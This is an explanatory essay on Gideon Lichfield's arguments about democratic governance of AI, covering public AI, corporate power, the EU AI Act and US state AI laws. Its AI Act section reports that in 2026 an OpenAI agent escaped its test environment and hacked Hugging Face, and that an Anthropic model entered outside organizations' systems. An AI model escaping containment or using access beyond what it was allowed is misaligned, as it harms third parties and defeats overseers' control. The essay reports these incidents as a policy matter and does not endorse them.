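# Gideon Lichfield on how democracies should govern AI

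## Who is Gideon Lichfield, and why does he think AI companies hold too much power?

Gideon Lichfield is a British journalist who edited two of the best-known technology magazines in the United States and now writes about how to redesign democratic government. He studied physics and philosophy, then spent 16 years at The Economist as a science writer and as a correspondent in Mexico City, Moscow, Jerusalem and New York. In 2012 he joined the founding team of the business news site Quartz, and in December 2017 he moved to MIT Technology Review, according to *Wired names Lichfield its editorial director* (Roush, 2021), which reported his appointment at WIRED from March 2021. In a memo of May 31, 2023, published in *Wired EIC Lichfield is departing* (Roush, 2023), he told his staff that he was leaving and wanted to work on how societies can govern themselves "peaceably and for the common good".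 He left that August, according to Harvard Magazine's *Are Creators the Future of Democracy?*, and started his newsletter, Futurepolis, in 2024. Harvard's Ash Center for Democratic Governance and Innovation made him a policy fellow for 2025–26. The Ash Center's *Gideon Lichfield* profile also lists a 2024–25 fellowship at Berkeley on public AI, meaning AI models, data and computing built for public purposes and under public control. His consulting clients include tech companies, media outlets and pro-democracy organizations, according to Tech Policy Press' *Gideon Lichfield* page.

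Lichfield sees AI policy as part of a larger movement to reinvent government. In *A Map of the Future of Governance*, a 2024 talk at the FWD50 conference, he said this movement also includes government procurement, the fight against disinformation and citizens' assemblies, which are groups chosen by lottery to deliberate on a public question. So his complaint about AI companies starts with a complaint about governments.

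### Institutions older than the telegraph

Lichfield gave a full version of that complaint in *Gideon Lichfield on Fairness & Storytelling*, a 2026 interview on the podcast That Business of Meaning. Today's systems of representation, he said, date from the eighteenth century, before railways and the telegraph, when information and goods moved slowly and change was slow. Consulting a whole nation was impractical, so citizens delegated decisions to a few people. The designers of the American system also wanted that group to be small. They trusted educated, fairly prosperous men to decide and did not intend to create a democracy. Later generations added new pieces to that system, and Lichfield calls the result a "kludge".

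He traces several present failures to this origin. People can vote but have little part in decisions, so they hardly feel like citizens at the national level. Legislatures take years to pass a law and then rarely revise it. Free-speech law developed when information was scarce and the danger was suppression, but now lies and "general slop" crowd out useful information. Lichfield would keep the principle of free speech but rethink its purpose.

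Polarization, he thinks, explains only part of this. Without it, the structures would still be "pretty inadequate", and they had been getting worse for at least a couple of decades. He is therefore impatient with American campaigners who assume that a Democratic victory would restore democracy. In *Every system can be gamed* (2025), a March episode of *Riskgaming*, the podcast of the venture capital firm Lux Capital, he had already said that American democracy "was creaking and it was elitist" before Trump's return. He also drew on the historian Sophia Rosenfeld's idea that the twentieth century brought a growing technocracy, decision-making by unelected experts, which many people came to see as remote from their needs. He still expects Congress, the courts and the separation of powers to be around in 30 or 40 years, and wants them to work much better.

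The security researcher Bruce Schneier makes a similar case in *Reimagining Democracy*. He calls representative government the best system people could invent with eighteenth-century technology, and a way around the difficulty of travel and communication.

Lichfield thinks the purpose of democracy is fairness: "It's the system where the bullies don't get to win." Alternation in office stops anyone from consolidating power the way a monarch can, and people who are poor or left out gain a voice to press for better treatment. As a process, he defines democracy as shared problem solving. People who disagree about many things face a problem together because they live in the same place, and they settle it by a procedure they trust enough to accept the result, even if nobody likes it completely. These definitions suggest two questions about any powerful company: who can restrain its leaders, and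 what part do the people who live with their decisions have in making them? Lichfield does not present these as a test, but in his case against the AI companies he comes close to saying that nobody can restrain their leaders and that the people affected have no part in the decisions.

The age of the institutions cannot be the whole problem, however, since much the same legislatures and courts eventually brought railroads and oil trusts under control. What they have to govern must have changed too, and Lichfield suggests the difference is speed.

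### From product to infrastructure

He set out this argument in the newsletter essay *"So what, kinda like a bridge, but for AI"?* in February 2025, the week before an international AI summit in Paris. The essay opens with a simplified history of roads, railways, electricity and telephones. One or a few companies start building something new. Building it everywhere does not pay, so access is patchy. A monopolist charges too much, while competitors may produce incompatible versions, such as railways with different gauges. The technology may also be dangerous. Eventually the government realizes that society needs it and steps in to widen access, set standards, cut prices and impose safety rules. Britain nationalized electricity; the United States created incentives to build more of it, broke up Standard Oil and regulated the railroads. In his account, a product becomes infrastructure only through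 this process.

Lichfield credits an essay by Robin Berjon with the point that digital infrastructure now spreads faster than governments can react. The internet makes digital services available almost everywhere, and they are often free at first, apart from the personal data users hand over. Competing versions do no harm, because people choose the one they like. Many people think AI could be dangerous, but because it is a general-purpose technology, they cannot agree how. So by the time everyone depends on a service, the old reasons for governments to intervene are mostly missing.

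In his *Riskgaming* interview, Lichfield told Lux Capital's hosts that if AI companies provide the infrastructure on which business, government and civil society all depend, "they call the shots about what gets built" and decide whether an AI may produce hate speech or misinformation. He said citizens and governments have at that point "kind of lost control" of their own fates.

He described this as a world we might end up with, and that caution is warranted. In the February essay he treats AI as infrastructure already, but he offers no measure of dependence, such as what it would cost a hospital or a ministry to change suppliers. He concedes that anyone who wants free AI has "a plethora of options", but argues that those options may not last, because an AI service could change radically, as Twitter did under a new owner. That is a fair worry about any single company, but a weaker one about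 all of them together, unless they change in the same direction or users find it hard to leave.

The history is also less tidy than his sketch. Congress did not regulate the railroads until 1887, more than half a century after the first American lines opened, and Standard Oil had operated for four decades when the Supreme Court ordered its breakup in 1911. The European Union adopted its AI Act within two years of ChatGPT's release, though it had begun drafting earlier. Measured in years, governments have been quicker this time. Lichfield's argument works only if delay is measured by how much habits, contracts and fortunes already depend on a technology when the rules arrive. That is plausible, but he mostly asserts it.

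Lichfield expects governance to catch up with digital technology eventually, though he thinks it will take a while. He borrows a contrast from the British author James Plunkett between "physical land", which industrial societies more or less worked out how to govern a century ago, and "digital land", where they have barely begun to do so. In physical land, factory labor, urban disease and pollution did terrible damage before unions, labor laws and social insurance caught up.

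Lichfield thinks the usual remedies are too weak. Regulation works for water companies and bridges because everyone can recognize contaminated water or a collapsed bridge, but AI can go wrong in any number of ways. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, take power from the big companies but don't ensure that whoever gains it serves the public. Inviting citizens to help define "good" AI works only if companies and regulators are willing to listen. He therefore proposes public versions of the AI stack, meaning the data centers, training data, models and applications that make up an AI service.

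### The nine faults of private AI

Lichfield put his case against the companies themselves in a footnote. He supposed that Futurepolis readers hardly needed it, but listed nine faults just in case. He didn't categorize them, so the last column below groups them by the kind of problem each one mainly describes.

| Fault | Lichfield's complaint | Kind of problem |
|---|---|---|
| Enshittification | Services get worse as companies tighten their hold on a market | Market power |
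| Lock-in | Companies make it hard to leave, for example by obstructing data export | Market power |
| Concentration of wealth and power | Hugely valuable companies can make governments do their bidding | Market power |
| Perverse incentives | The race to build the biggest model comes before users' needs and sweeps in copyrighted or junk data | Product quality |
| Lowest common denominator | Companies favor general usability over tools for pressing social problems | Product quality |
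| Cultural biases | Mostly English training data skews answers in other languages | Product quality |
| No values | Models repeat hate and falsehood from their training data, and companies may or may not moderate them | Accountability |
| No accountability | Outsiders do not know what went into a model or who will take the blame if it fails | Accountability |
| Other negative externalities | Others bear costs such as the climate impact of data centers | Accountability |

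Some entries fit more than one column. Enshittification is a decline in quality that market power makes possible, and the use of copyrighted data is equally a question of accountability to authors. More seriously, private ownership does not cause all nine problems. Lichfield says that less training data exists in languages other than English, and a ministry building a model would face the same shortage. A government data center would also use electricity. The market-power entries are the most closely tied to who owns the technology, yet two of them, enshittification and lock-in, describe a general pattern in tech services that Lichfield expects AI to follow.

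"No values" is no longer a good description of the leading models. Nine months before the essay, OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave and whose instructions they should follow when instructions conflict. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, describing the character and values it wants them to have. Both companies use these texts in training, so how a model responds to a request to defend Nazism depends on much more than what happened to be in its training data.

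Lichfield's other point in the same entry, that a company may stop moderating when that suits its business, is stronger. He drew an analogy to Meta, which had just ended fact-checking and begun to allow some hate speech it used to block. The behavior documents are a form of self-governance, in which AI companies set and enforce their own rules and can rewrite them. OpenAI revised the Model Spec the same month as Lichfield's essay, putting more emphasis on intellectual freedom. Anthropic's 2026 constitution replaced a much shorter list of principles. Neither change looks sinister, but the companies didn't need anyone else's consent. A worse case came in July 2025, when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted praise of Hitler after xAI had loosened its instructions on politically incorrect claims. xAI apologized and withdrew the change. The problem is better described as values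 that the owner can alter at will. No comment by Lichfield on the OpenAI or Anthropic documents has surfaced.

"No accountability" covers two complaints, one about secrecy and one about blame. Lichfield compares relying on ChatGPT to trusting a bridge without knowing what the builders made it from. This overstates the secrecy about testing, because leading developers publish system cards, which report the trials they ran before release and the risks they found, although the developer usually chooses what to include. He is largely right about training data. Companies averaged 40 points out of 100 in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford-led scoring of what they disclose, down from 58 a year earlier, and training data was among the areas where they disclosed least. IBM scored 95, so the other companies are at least partly choosing not to disclose more.

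The bridge comparison misleads in one respect, because an engineer can work out a good deal about a bridge from its steel and concrete, but a complete list of training texts would not tell anyone how a model will behave. Independent tests of the finished model are therefore more useful than the list alone. Neither kind of disclosure answers his question about blame. Courts and legislatures still have to decide who pays when a model does harm.

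### The distraction of "general" intelligence

Lichfield listed the race toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people across the whole range of mental work, among the perverse incentives. He returned to it two months later in *When Will AI Be Smarter Than Humans?* (2025), a Bloomberg column of April 13 that the Taipei Times (2025) reprinted. He wrote that predictions of imminent AGI are partly hype to attract investors, and that for most people the term is "at best a distraction and at worst deliberate misdirection".

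Lichfield objects to the idea of artificial general intelligence partly because forecasters mean different things by it. The journalists Ezra Klein and Kevin Roose meant AI that can do almost any single cognitive task as well as a person. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic meant AI that can do work worthy of a Nobel Prize, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind meant AI that thinks like a human in every respect. Lichfield's deeper objection is that human intelligence is not general either. It evolved for creatures of our size, diet and social habits, and a spider reading vibrations in its web has abilities that we lack. He argued that machines will likewise be good at some things and poor at others, so there is no sharp threshold for them to cross.

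He backed this with the limits of large language models, the text-trained systems behind ChatGPT. He said they could pass a bar exam but botch turning a client conversation into a legal brief. Even a model that matched people on every separate task would be "dumb as a brick" in an office, because working life consists of conflicting priorities, hunches and other people. He was describing the models of spring 2025, and models have since moved well past several of those limits. He also said that a model that beat the hard tests would still count as narrow, which partly protects his claim from counterexamples but makes it hard to refute and less useful for predicting what AI will be able to do.

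Lichfield's practical advice, to ask of each new system "What does it actually do?", is more convincing. The argument about corporate power needs only that question, because a company can dictate terms through a fairly ordinary service if enough people cannot do without it, whether or not anyone ever builds something that deserves the name AGI. Lichfield still expected AI to take over parts of many jobs, and he expected agents, systems that carry out actions as well as analyze information, to improve dramatically. He worried that millions of agents interacting online might trigger one another, as trading algorithms have done in market "flash crashes", or that malicious actors would deploy them in swarms.

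## Would publicly owned AI reduce dependence on private companies?

In the Futurepolis essay of February 7, 2025, which treated AI as infrastructure, Lichfield asked readers to imagine a whole parallel set of AI technology that governments would build and own. He later added a note that other bodies could build it too. He proposed this partly because he judged regulation, open-weight models and consultation with citizens too weak. The World Economic Forum republished the essay in 2025 as *Public AI infrastructure*.

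### The remedies he sets aside

Lichfield doubts regulation because AI can go wrong in too many ways, which is a reasonable objection to a single standard for "AI". But governments already regulate electricity, another general-purpose technology, with separate rules for house wiring, kettles and heart monitors. AI used for a particular task also fails in recognizable ways, such as rejecting qualified job applicants because of their race or missing tumors on X-rays. His argument applies mainly to rules for general-purpose models, and much less to rules for particular uses.

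Lichfield compares releasing an open-weight model to publishing a building's blueprints without saying how the builders worked or where the materials came from. A truly open-source model would also come with its training data and methods. He doesn't think openness alone is enough, because other people could use such models to make products "exactly as bad for all the same reasons". That goes too far, because anyone who has downloaded a model can keep running the same version whatever its developer does next, and can move it from one hosting company to another. This removes much of the lock-in he lists among the faults of private AI.

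Public ownership has a clearer advantage over consultation because a public body with its own models would not need a company's permission to act on what citizens want.

### What governments would build

The essay lists four parts of publicly owned AI. Public data centers would let public bodies, researchers and small businesses train and run models. Public training datasets, which some advocates call an "open Library of Alexandria", would leave out junk and stolen copyrighted work, and people could tailor them to a particular culture or to a use such as climate modeling. Open-source foundation models, large models that others adapt for their own purposes, would have "democratic values built in". Standards, goals and governance mechanisms would steer AI development toward social benefit.

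Governance gets one line, though it is much of the difficulty. Someone has to decide which values count as democratic, and a minister may be as tempted as a chief executive to change that decision. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standard of ideological neutrality. An administration that owned a model could go further. In a November 2026 post for The GovLab, which studies innovation in governance, Luca Cominassi and Marco Bani argue that public money is only the first step toward public AI. They say Europe must also make political choices about who controls it and who decides its purpose, and should make them democratically.

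Lichfield thinks public AI is hard to explain because it has no good historical parallel. Governments usually build infrastructure to fill gaps that private companies leave. A public AI system would instead duplicate one that already exists, like laying a second national railroad network rather than subsidizing branch lines to remote places. So he offers several partial comparisons.

Lichfield uses the BBC and PBS as examples of the values public AI could serve. Private media can push misinformation or a party line, so many governments created broadcasters with a duty to support a healthy civil society, and public AI services could have the same duty. His models for research are CERN, the European physics laboratory, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. CERN pools billions that its member countries could not raise alone, and DARPA funds work that matters to national security whether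 or not it makes a profit. Public AI on this pattern might produce a medical model for public-health research, or models that help with affordable housing or the justice system. He uses the post office as an example of guaranteed service, since people can still send a letter affordably if FedEx drops their region or raises its prices. He uses the public library to make nearly the same point about access to knowledge.

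The argument for public ownership depends most on the comparison with a public utility. Lichfield says the state can forbid a private company to do harm but cannot force it to do good, whereas it can require a public water utility to fund the sewage system or irrigate parks. But governments do impose such duties on private companies. The license of ITV, a commercial broadcaster in Britain, requires it to make news programs, and American phone companies must pay into a fund that subsidizes rural service. A government could likewise require a large AI company to support Welsh or Estonian, though public ownership may make such duties easier to enforce.

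Lichfield has weakened the post office and library comparisons. When Danny Crichton, one of Lux Capital's hosts, raised the cost of AI for people in Africa, Lichfield replied that wider access was "going to happen anyway", through open models and small versions that run on a phone or laptop. He acknowledged that people would still need a decent internet connection and computing capacity, but he now based his case more on the data that goes into models and the values they encode.

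### The government supermarket

Lichfield compares publicly owned AI to an imaginary government supermarket chain. Existing supermarkets sell a lot of unhealthy or unsustainable food, and in some places one chain has a monopoly. The government's chain would sell organic, local, low-sugar food at cost, open branches everywhere and teach cooking for free. It would buy so much that the food industry would change what it produced, and private supermarkets would change what they sold. Better health would cut medical bills and raise tax revenue, more than repaying the initial outlay. In the analogy, the food's origins represent training data, the food represents models, the government's shops represent data centers, and the private supermarkets and food industry represent the commercial AI sector.

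Of the comparisons, this one best explains how a public option might change private companies as well as compete with them. Lichfield admits that the plan "sounds crazy" for supermarkets, but wonders whether governments should do it anyway. A public chain would have to be large to change what companies sell, since one with a handful of shops will not persuade a cereal maker to change its recipe. The mayor New York elected in November 2025 had promised only five city-owned grocery stores.

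The comparison is also weak on standards and upkeep. Nutritionists broadly agree that people should eat less sugar, but people agree much less about what an AI should say on immigration or religion. Last year's bread recipe still makes good bread, while an AI model falls behind within months as competitors release better ones. The government would have to update its model as quickly as the richest companies in the world do, or offer a more basic one and hope that people used it.

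### The arithmetic

In the essay, Lichfield cited a press figure of $56 million for a European open-source model. He presumed, apparently correctly, that this referred to OpenEuroLLM, a consortium that builds models for Europe's languages. The sum was less than a tenth of what the French company Mistral had raised in one funding round. He wrote that it was also "less than one six-hundredth" of the €30–35 billion one study estimated for the first three years of a "CERN for AI", a shared center with massive computing power.

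That fraction is right only for the upper half of the range. *AI's English focus puts many countries at a disadvantage* (Meyer, 2025), a Fortune report from that month, converted €37.4 million to $38.6 million, or about $1.03 to the euro. At that rate, €30 billion is $31 billion, or 553 times $56 million, and €35 billion is $36.1 billion, or 645 times. The multiple reaches 600 at about €32.6 billion.

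However, the $56 million was too high. OpenEuroLLM's whole budget was the €37.4 million that Meyer converted, and AIwire (2025) reported that €20.6 million of it came from the EU's Digital Europe Programme. A CERN for AI would cost between 802 and 936 times the full budget, so Lichfield understated the gap. The comparison is still rough, because the consortium trains on supercomputers that governments had already paid for.

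Some enthusiasts for publicly owned AI were encouraged by reports that the Chinese lab DeepSeek had trained its R1 model for $6 million. Lichfield thought that number was probably a massive underestimate. He was right to be wary, because it covered only the final training run of the model R1 was built on and left out earlier research and experiments.

Commercial spending has grown considerably since. *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (Fortune, October 2026) put planned capital spending for the year at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. The total is up to $740 billion, or about $2 billion a day, though not all of it is for AI.

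| Public project | Cost | Time the four companies take to spend as much |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEuroLLM, whole budget | $38.6 million | 27 minutes |
| Current AI, a foundation launched at the Paris summit, initial commitments | $400 million | 5 hours |
| "CERN for AI", first three years | $31–36 billion | 15–18 days |

Even the most ambitious proposal would cost less than 5 percent of what four companies plan to spend in one year. Europe could afford it, but the money would not buy a parallel ecosystem nearly as large as the companies' own.

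### Who would pay?

On *Riskgaming*, Crichton asked whether public models would waste taxpayers' money when companies were already willing to build them. His colleague Laurence Pevsner expected a fiercer version of the fights that have blocked a public health-insurance option in the United States. People who like Claude or ChatGPT would ask why they should pay for another product. People on the left, who might otherwise support a public option, often distrust AI and would not want it in government.

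Lichfield agreed that public AI was a harder sell in America. He thought the comparison with health care failed because people see a public health option as largely replacing private care, while public AI would exist alongside commercial products. This should reassure people who fear losing a favorite chatbot, but it gives satisfied users no reason to pay for a second one, and Lichfield offered no argument aimed at people who distrust AI. He expected more interest in Britain and Europe, where governments might want soft power of the kind the BBC brings. They could open their systems to other countries, and even Americans might end up using them.

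Lichfield was unsure how to fund public AI. He suggested that governments might give private investors a reason to contribute, since small businesses would gain infrastructure that freed them from the big AI companies, but he added, "I don't know. I think that is tricky." The small businesses that would benefit cannot finance a data center, and investors who could would normally want a return, which brings back the profit motive that public AI is supposed to avoid.

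### What governments have built so far

Current AI, which launched days after Lichfield's essay, did draw in private money. Its initial backers included Google and Salesforce as well as the French government and several philanthropic foundations. It hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years for open datasets, tools and other public-interest work. Taking Google's money seems at odds with reducing dependence on Google, but it can still pay for datasets that no company would assemble.

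The OpenEuroLLM consortium took 22 months to produce its first official model. According to its *Prelude 9B* announcement, the consortium trained the model on about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) using 1,024 graphics chips in Leonardo, a public supercomputer in Italy. It released the model with its code, training logs and most of its training data, and is still preparing the rest of the data. Lichfield finds that open-weight models lack this openness.

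The results are respectable for the budget. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Prelude 9B* that the model beat every other fully open model compared in the consortium's own German tests. It was clearly behind Qwen3.5 9B, an open-weight model of the same size from the Chinese company Alibaba, although the two had about the same average across languages. Prelude can't replace ChatGPT yet because it continues a text but does not follow instructions. The consortium has also given it no safety training, so the democratic values have yet to be built in. OpenEuroLLM promises a version with further training within weeks, and its project page lists the next step as a model more than three times as large. About 80 percent of the training material is English, mathematics and code, so public ownership has not removed the language imbalance that Lichfield blames on private AI.

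Switzerland moved faster. Its two federal institutes of technology and the national supercomputing center released Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. About 40 percent of its training data was in languages other than English. The developers honored websites' requests to be left out of AI training, even requests made after crawlers had copied the pages. Apertus also comes in a conversational version, which anyone can use through a nonprofit service, the Public AI Inference Utility. This is the closest thing so far to Lichfield's public library, though the smaller Apertus scores lower than Prelude on the German tests.

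Governments have put more money into computers than into AI models. Britain spent £225 million on Isambard-AI, a computer with 5,448 Nvidia chips that opened to researchers in July 2025. At the Paris summit, the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", very large computing centers that public and private investors would finance jointly. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, compared the plan to CERN. In the United States, a federal pilot program has given researchers computing time since January 2024, some of it donated by Nvidia and Microsoft. California passed a law in 2025 to plan a public computing cloud, CalCompute, but left the funding to later budgets.

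These projects reduce dependence on private companies in some layers of the AI stack but not in others. Prelude closely follows the design of Alibaba's Qwen 3 and was trained partly on text from a collection that Nvidia prepared. Leonardo and Isambard-AI both run on Nvidia chips, so a university that trains a model on one of these public machines may no longer need OpenAI but still depends on Nvidia. Lichfield's four parts do not include chips.

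### The cheaper way out

Many businesses have found an alternative to the leading American models without government help. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American startups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customize. Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026).

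This counts against Lichfield's dismissal of open-weight models. A company that can download a competent model can already leave OpenAI or Google, without American taxpayers having to fund an alternative. That further weakens his argument from guaranteed access, which his comments to Crichton had already weakened. But the adopters chose these models for price and quality, and companies such as DoorDash aren't expected to build models for public purposes such as housing policy. This fits his complaint that open-weight models spread power without directing it to public ends. The adopters have also replaced one set of private suppliers with another. Alibaba and DeepSeek can stop publishing new versions at any time, and the committee chairs warn that removing the models later would take years.

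The trend supports a smaller public AI effort than the parallel ecosystem Lichfield described. Governments could run and adapt open-weight models on publicly owned computers, and reserve their training budgets for the languages, sciences and public services that companies neglect. Lichfield does not seem to have commented on the 2026 figures.

### Stories about public AI

Lichfield's recent work on public AI has focused more on how people imagine it than on how to fund it. In the February essay he complained that "public AI" was a dull name and that its advocates had explained it only to policy specialists. In 2026 he became a judge of the Protopian Prize, a short-story contest that ran from May 1 to July 31. The event page *Protopian Prize* lists the hosts as Metagov, which describes itself as a laboratory for digital self-governance, and the Public AI Network, the coalition that Lichfield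 credits with teaching him what he knows about public AI. Kevin Kelly, another judge, coined the word "protopian" for a future that improves step by step without becoming perfect.

The Protopian Prize accepts entries of 500 to 6,000 words and awards $5,000 to the winner in each of two categories, according to the science fiction writer Karl Schroeder in *Forget Saving the World. Tell Us What 'Better' Looks Like*. Lichfield took the Public AI category and the novelist Ruthanna Emrys took Democratic Futures. The two will edit an anthology of the winners for MIT Press, according to Solarpunk Presents' *The Protopian Prize*.

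Lichfield told That Business of Meaning that people cannot picture AI outside the control of big tech companies, or democracy beyond their present idea of it, "because the stories are not there". He said better stories would give them a sense of what to demand from their leaders or try to build themselves, but that this was a first step and a great deal more would have to follow. The launch notice, Metagov's *Seminar*, asked for "actionable steps" toward public AI, including the laws, institutions or incentives that would make AI augment people's abilities instead of taking their jobs. That is a lot for a short story to cover, and Lichfield's own essay says little about such steps.

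On November 17, Metagov published *Heal the Game* (Rosenbaum, 2026), the runner-up in the Democratic Futures category. The story is set in a revived American factory town in the twenty-second century. The nearest big city paid for the town's fifty-story vertical farm and gave it to the town.

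## How should governments write AI laws, and which level of government should write them?

Public AI would leave most AI in private hands, so governments would still need laws for the companies that build it. Lichfield's complaint about slow legislatures applies especially to technology laws. He told Lux Capital's hosts that such a law "just sits there for decades", although the technology has probably changed completely before the law passes. He had not yet seen anyone work out how to fix this.

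Lichfield is right that laws can stay in place for decades. Congress wrote its main statute on police access to stored email in 1986, when people rarely left messages on a server for long. The statute's text still gives less protection to messages more than 180 days old.

Lichfield's example is the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, with most of the rules aimed at particular uses such as hiring and credit scoring. ChatGPT came out 19 months later, while legislators were still negotiating, and they had to add rules for general-purpose models. In 2025, Lichfield expected AI agents to cause the same problem. He said they were "about to explode" and that he didn't think the Act had "any kind of conception" of their impact.

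### Does the AI Act cover agents?

The Act has no chapter on agents, but it defines AI systems as operating with varying levels of autonomy. When the Commission decides which models pose a "systemic risk", it can consider how autonomous a model is and what tools the model can use. Developers of those models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. These duties are broad enough to cover an agent without an amendment.

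The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026, more than five years after they were proposed, and almost immediately had a case about AI agents. That summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organizations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), drawing on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The Commission has asked leading developers, among other things, whether they run models in environments the models cannot escape.

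On December 6, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's yearly sales.

The Act may not cover either incident, because it exempts research and both happened during tests. The Commission may argue that the companies failed to assess risks during internal research, but Constantin found lawyers who think the exemption covers testing. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, had already written in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026) that the OpenAI incident exposed a "huge blind spot in AI policy". So Lichfield was right to expect trouble with agents but mostly wrong about the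 reason. The drafters allowed for autonomous systems but assumed the danger would begin when a company released one.

The Act is also easier to change than he suggests, though changes can weaken the rules as well as update them. The Commission can adjust the computing threshold for systemic risk without new legislation. In November 2025, it proposed delaying the rules on high-risk uses, which legislators had approved only the year before.

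### Less detail, stronger agencies

Lichfield's proposal comes from Marietje Schaake, a Dutch former member of the European Parliament. She favors principles-based laws, which state the harms to prevent and the rights to protect and leave technical detail to an agency. In a podcast recorded before the 2024 American election and summarized in Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Is Tech Too Fast to be Governed?* (2025), Lichfield said governments should "put less detail into the laws" and give "more latitude" to the agencies that enforce them. He conceded that giving unelected regulators more power can feel undemocratic, and suggested citizens' assemblies as a check.

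The European dispute gives this idea some support. The broad duty to assess risk covers behavior that nobody had seen when legislators wrote it, while the more precise exemption for research may excuse the companies.

But broad principles are expensive to obey. The EU's data protection law, GDPR, is close to Schaake's model. It requires companies to process personal data fairly and collect only what they need, and national agencies enforce it. Yet Lichfield has cited GDPR as a law whose bureaucracy is overwhelming smaller firms. A large company can pay lawyers to work out what "fairly" means for its product, while a small one has to guess. Lichfield doesn't address this tension.

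Agencies can be slow as well. California's voters created a privacy agency in 2020 and told it to write rules on automated decisions, which it finished in 2025.

The remedy has a further problem in the United States. For forty years, federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in June 2024 with *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. Suppose Congress told AI developers to take reasonable care against serious harm, and an agency decided that this duty covered internal testing. Before the ruling, a court that found the wording unclear would have upheld the agency's interpretation if it was reasonable. Now the developer can argue in court that a different interpretation is better, and less detailed laws are more open to such challenges.

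*Loper Bright* doesn't rule out principles-based law. The Court said that Congress may still give an agency the power to define a term or fill in details, and judges will then check that the agency stays within the limits of that power. American legislators could write laws that don't specify the technology, but they would have to define the agency's powers precisely. The decision concerns federal agencies, so it doesn't apply in Europe, and state courts can follow their own rules on state agencies. Lichfield does not appear to have commented on the decision.

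The remedy also depends on state capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions. Discussing a report by Jennifer Pahlka, the founder of Code for America, Lichfield told Lux Capital's hosts that government runs on technology but is "terribly bad at managing it and at procuring it". He blamed complicated procedures, and said Elon Musk would have gone after those instead of firing people if he had really wanted efficiency. Lichfield was thinking mainly of public services, such as benefits that Estonia pays without waiting for an application. But an AI regulator would have the same trouble, since it would need to compete with AI companies for engineers and buy enough computing power to test the companies' models. If an agency cannot do this, giving it more latitude would shift decisions from a slow legislature to officials who don't know enough to make them well.

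### A pause for developers, free rein for states

Lichfield addressed the division of power between Washington and the states in May 2025. House Republicans had just passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state and local AI laws. They said that dozens of states were producing conflicting and often badly drafted laws that would hold back innovation. More than 140 organizations, including universities and labor unions, answered that the moratorium would let AI companies do great social harm without consequences.

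In *Why Both Sides Are Right—and Wrong—About A Moratorium on State AI Laws*, Lichfield (2025) accepted a pause on developer rules, which constrain how companies build, test or release AI systems. But he wanted the states to pass as many use rules as they liked, meaning laws that constrain what people and organizations do with AI.

Lichfield drew his case for the pause from two supporters of lighter regulation. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a center-right think tank, had proposed a "learning period" with no new general AI regulator, no licensing and no open-ended liability for algorithms. Kevin Frazier had argued in the magazine *Reason* that Google and Microsoft might absorb the cost of 50 sets of rules, while small labs and university teams would struggle. Frazier cited bills in California, Rhode Island and New York, and Lichfield agreed that laws like these would burden the industry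 and could favor the largest companies.

He said such laws were a tiny minority, however. Most of the state laws he found dealt with use:

- New Hampshire and Alabama had banned AI deepfakes in political campaigns.
- Indiana and North Carolina had prohibited AI-generated revenge porn.
- Illinois had told employers not to let AI hiring tools infer applicants' race from their zip codes.

These laws were a patchwork too, Lichfield admitted, but so are building codes.

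Frazier also argued that many use rules are unnecessary because existing law covers the harm. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, added that a state could rewrite a rule about chatbots to cover all similar systems, AI or not, so that the moratorium would allow it. Lichfield partly agreed. He thought Illinois probably didn't need a special ban on racial discrimination by AI, since discrimination in hiring was already illegal. But he argued that AI has so many uses that it "might make possible harms that no existing legislation contemplates".

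That is a good reply, but it weakens his position on developers. To dismiss the fear that a pause would leave them unrestrained, he quoted Chilson's point that tort liability (the right to sue for harm) and consumer protection law would still apply. But if nobody can foresee all the harmful uses of AI, existing law may not cover every harm a company causes by building it carelessly.

Lichfield's endorsement of a "Thierer-type" pause on constraints on developers also conflicts with his earlier advice. Principles-based law needs a capable agency, but the first thing Thierer's learning period would block is a new general-purpose AI regulator. Lichfield did not say whether he accepted that restriction.

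Lichfield wanted the country to treat the 50 state legislatures as laboratories for rules on how AI is used. He expected many of their laws to be badly drafted, unnecessary or in conflict, and called that "the whole point" because Congress could learn from the results. He told AI companies to welcome this, since evidence from the states might protect them from a less friendly government later. He called it a "giant controlled experiment", but states pass laws that suit their own politics, and a state with a deepfake ban may differ from its neighbor in many other ways, which makes the ban's effects hard to isolate. Comparing states could still reveal that a rule is unenforceable.

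The best argument against letting states experiment with developer rules as well is that a company builds one model for the whole country, so a strict state can in effect decide for everyone. Alabama's deepfake law, by contrast, mainly affects campaigns in Alabama. Lichfield only hints at this argument when he complains of a maze of conflicting rules.

### Speed limits and brakes

Lichfield compared rules for AI developers to telling GM and Ford what cars they can build, and rules for AI use to telling people how fast they can drive. He wrote that speed limits help the car industry because they make driving safer.

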